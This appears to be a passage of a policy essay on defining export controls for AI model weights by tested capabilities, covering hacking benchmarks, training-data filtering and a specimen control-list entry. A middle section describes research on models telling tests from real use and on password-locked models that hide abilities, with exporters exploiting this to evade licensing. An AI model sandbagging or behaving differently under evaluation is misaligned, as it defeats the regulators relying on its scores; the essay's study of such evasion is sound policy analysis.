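It is much less certain that such answers help a beginner in a laboratory. In a trial in the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code. Half could use language models and the others only the internet. About 5 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second completed the core tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The group with language models did better on four of the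 five individual tasks, but the trial was too small to show that the models were the reason.

The trial was published in early 2026, when developers had already moved on to newer models, so its result cannot be used to clear the models of late 2026. The most relevant kind of test is also slow, since a laboratory trial takes months and dozens of volunteers, whereas the British institute can run a model against Zero Energy overnight for a few hundred dollars. Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon, not because a test had shown that it would.

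### Why a score is hard to turn into a rule

Good tests quickly become too easy. The institute spent five months on Zero Energy and meant it to stay difficult for some time, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it the first time the institute used it. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent when the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on it. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra then scored 100 per cent.

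Harder tests exist for now. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, describes one that uses real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the test's Hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved an Elite challenge.

A test on which every model gets full marks is a bigger problem for researchers than for a control list, because researchers can no longer use it to rank models. For a control list, the test only has to show whether a model can do something dangerous, and a network takeover is no less harmful because ten models can carry one out. The 300-kilometre limit likewise remained meaningful when most rockets could fly farther.

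Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. The institute gave models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which takes no skill, had improved earlier models' results by up to 59 per cent. The software around the model, such as the programs it can run and the notes it can keep, also affects scores. A buyer could raise the token budget and improve the software after the sale without changing the weights. The institute therefore describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

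A model may also score lower on a test than its abilities allow. Joe Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not as well as people could. An exporter could also cause low scores deliberately. In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues trained models to hide chosen abilities unless the user typed a password, with little change in their other scores. The exporter could submit such a model to a licensing officer and give the foreign buyer the password.

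Testers can partly solve the problem of hidden abilities with extra training. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues showed that training on a few good examples was usually enough to restore an ability that a model had been trained to hide. But this training can also give a model new abilities, so testers have to decide how much of it is fair.

### Moonshot's filter

Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to remove the model's hacking ability rather than hide it. The company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training text and reinforcement learning tasks. It said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would push the limit of hacking ability further (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

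K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's own test, which asks a model to find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. A version trained without the filter scored 90.5 per cent, and the previous model had scored 33 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The filter therefore removed 9.5 points from what would have been a 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth.

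The rest probably came from the model's general improvement at programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The British institute had already concluded that hacking ability increasingly emerges this way without special training, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

Filtering training data may still be worthwhile, because anyone who downloads a model can train out its refusals, whereas missing knowledge takes more work to put back. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of a small model's training data, and the model still lacked that knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of such text. That is a tiny amount for a frontier developer. The filtered model could still use the dangerous information if someone pasted it into a question.

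### A specimen entry

Suppose a drafter had used the British results from early 2026 to write this entry:

A control list could cover the weights of any AI model that takes over the network The Last Ones without human help in at least five of ten attempts, at a computing cost of no more than $1,000 per attempt.

A definition based on what an AI system can do specifies a task, a success rate and a cost limit. It does badly on most of the five tests that a good definition has to pass, even though it looks as precise as an entry for aluminium tubes.

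**Clear and objective specification.** If the costs were within the limit, the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, with six successes in ten attempts, would need a licence, and the older one, with three, would not. The difference could be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent will score three or fewer about a quarter of the time, and six or more about as often. If the true rate is exactly 50 per cent, two honest laboratories that each run ten attempts will disagree about whether the model needs a licence 47 per cent of the time.

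More attempts make the test more reliable. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would pass the ten-attempt test about once in seven tries, but would almost never succeed in 50 of 100 attempts. Running 100 attempts would cost about $17,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Whether a model close to the threshold passed would still depend on luck, so one laboratory's result would have to be final.

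The entry should also state that the tester removes the safeguards before testing, since a buyer with the weights can remove them too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, would then get the same classification.

**Foreign availability.** TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, which anyone can download, completed a simulated network attack in 2026. Refusing an American developer a licence to export a model with similar abilities would therefore achieve little. The drafter could exempt models that score no higher than the best open-weight model on the same test. BIS wrote a similar exemption into 4E091 but expressed it as a number of operations, a flaw that comparing test results would avoid.

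A capability test does not make export controls on model weights more effective, because the weights are still a file that is hard to stop at a border. The entry also leaves out hosted use, which was the government's concern with Fable 5. Covering hosted use would require a different entry that tests the model with its safeguards on, because users of a hosted model can't simply switch them off. Congress would probably also have to change the law.

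A developer could design around the entry by making its model worse at hacking, as Moonshot did. This is a much better outcome than the redesigns that followed the chip thresholds, because a model that can't take over a network poses less of the danger the drafter cares about.

The harmful ways to evade a capability test are to lock the model's abilities behind a password and to sell the model before its training is finished. For example, a developer could sell weights that score four out of ten, and the buyer could complete the training. The testing laboratory can guard against both by training the model on hacking tasks before testing it, up to a fixed limit. A limit of 10²² operations would cost about $14,000 in computing and would put a number on Biden's vague phrase about easy modification.

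A dollar limit covers more models as chips get cheaper. Suppose the limit is $1,000 and an attack takes $1,500 of computing today. If chips double their performance per dollar every two years, the attack will cost less than the limit in about 14 months. The model's weights would then need a licence even though nobody had changed them. A limit on tokens avoids this problem. The range should be hard, and the laboratory should have to review it every year.

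Publishing a test network would also let developers train on it. The laboratory would therefore have to publish a practice version and keep the real one secret. With these repairs, the weights of a model would need a licence if all of the following were true:

1. A government laboratory removed the model's safeguards, trained it on hacking tasks with up to 10²² operations, and ran it 100 times against a hardened test network.
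2. The model took over the network without human help in at least 50 runs, using no more than 100 million tokens in each.
3. No open-weight model has passed the same test.
4. The laboratory reviewed the test within the past 12 months.

The repaired entry is fairer and harder to get round, but exporters can no longer apply it themselves. They can measure an aluminium tube, but they need the laboratory to classify a model, and the developer learns the result only after paying for the training. A reseller could look up the file in a register of tested models, but changing a single weight produces a file that is not in the register. A model that no laboratory has tested would need no licence, so the list also needs another rule for which models must be tested.

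### Who sends a model for testing?

Several proposals deal with this gap, mostly as ways to regulate AI generally rather than to control exports.

| Proposal | Who decides | When the exporter knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute triggers a test | The testing laboratory | After training | Efficient models can stay below the trigger |
| The government classifies on request | A government agency | After it replies | Criteria may be secret |
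| Best open-weight model sets the threshold | Whoever tests the free models | May change with any release | A foreign company can move the threshold |
| End-use controls alone | The exporter, from what it knows about the buyer | Before each sale | Nothing stops misuse once the weights are abroad |

Heim and Koessler's proposal to use training compute as an initial filter fits the first of these. The weaknesses of compute would matter much less, because a harmless model above the trigger would have to be tested rather than licensed, so the trigger could be low. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million by the earlier arithmetic, and 100 attempts on a range would add 1 to 3 per cent at the median costs of the two Astra models. Developers of models below the trigger would still escape testing, but far fewer of them could reach the frontier than under a limit of 10²⁶.

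The Trump administration has chosen a system closer to classification on request. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days from 2 June to develop a secret benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models are "covered frontier models", and a developer can ask whether its model is one. The only consequence the order states is that the developer is invited to give the government early access to the model.

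The Congressional Research Service compares the new category to the sensors and lasers on the Wassenaar list, but notes that the order contains no definition. The administration finalised its framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covered.

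Some secrecy is justified, since a published benchmark would show attackers what the government worries about and give developers a test to train on. But a secret threshold gives up the main advantage of a list. According to hightechir's *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a developer must take part to learn whether its model is covered. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) adds that the government can widen or narrow the scope without telling the public. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, and the events of June make that hard to dispute.

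Publishing the scope of the test but keeping the questions secret, as schools do with examinations, would remove most of these objections. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, could run the test. OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI and making it the government's main evaluator of frontier models (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). CAISI has already tested Kimi K3 jointly with its British counterpart, which suggests that allied governments could share one test. A French developer would have little reason to send its weights to Washington, but it might accept testing by a European laboratory that used the same method.

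Tying the threshold to the best open-weight model would keep a list from covering what anyone can download, but the control might not last long. The AI Security Institute's 2025 tests found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and the gap later narrowed. A newly listed ability could therefore be available in an open-weight model within half a year, less time than BIS usually takes to write a rule. The threshold would also depend heavily on foreign companies. If Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro unfiltered instead of filtering it, the release might have raised the American threshold by several points.

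Regulators could avoid defining AI by relying only on end-use controls, which is close to what Microsoft wanted during the search for "emerging" technologies. This approach suits hosted models best, because the developer can see suspicious requests and close the account. Once the weights are exported, the developer can no longer see how the model is used, and an intelligence service that wants it for hacking can buy it through a company with an ordinary civilian business, such as accounting software.

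### The case for and against

The best argument for capability-based listing is that the danger comes from what a model can do, and every substitute, including training compute and model size, has failed to track it. A test would also apply equally to every company, which would have answered the complaint from Anthropic's defenders in June that rival models could do the same things. Mayer Brown's suggestion that BIS publish the features that concern it also supports this approach, as does the request from four members of Congress for Lutnick's criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for verifiable evidence in place of faith in institutions, and a published test could provide it.

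On the other side, BIS argued in 2025 that developers need to know before training whether a control will apply. Matheny had gone further in 2019, doubting that anyone could define AI software well enough for a list. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) would regulate the largest developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. The government would then not have to classify each model, but this approach suits export control poorly because a reseller in Singapore who isn't a developer can still pass on the weights.

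Another objection is that testing can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a later tester with a bigger budget or better tools may succeed where earlier ones failed. Engineers can calculate a rocket's limits from its design, but no one can yet do this for a neural network, so a control list based on tests would sometimes clear a dangerous model.

If hacking ability is largely a by-product of programming skill, a test for it would eventually cover most of the best general models. A bank in Warsaw that wanted a model to answer customers would need a licence because the model could also break into networks. The government could approve such sales routinely, as it does for many machine tools, but it would have to process many applications to find the few that matter.

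These objections are stronger against an entry that exporters apply on their own than against one that gives legal effect to an official test. An entry based on an official test is practical for hacking today, at least for a government that has the developers in its own country and laboratories as good as Britain's. In biology, written tests are cheap but are weak evidence of what a beginner could do, and the laboratory trials that would show this take so long that the models are out of date by the end.
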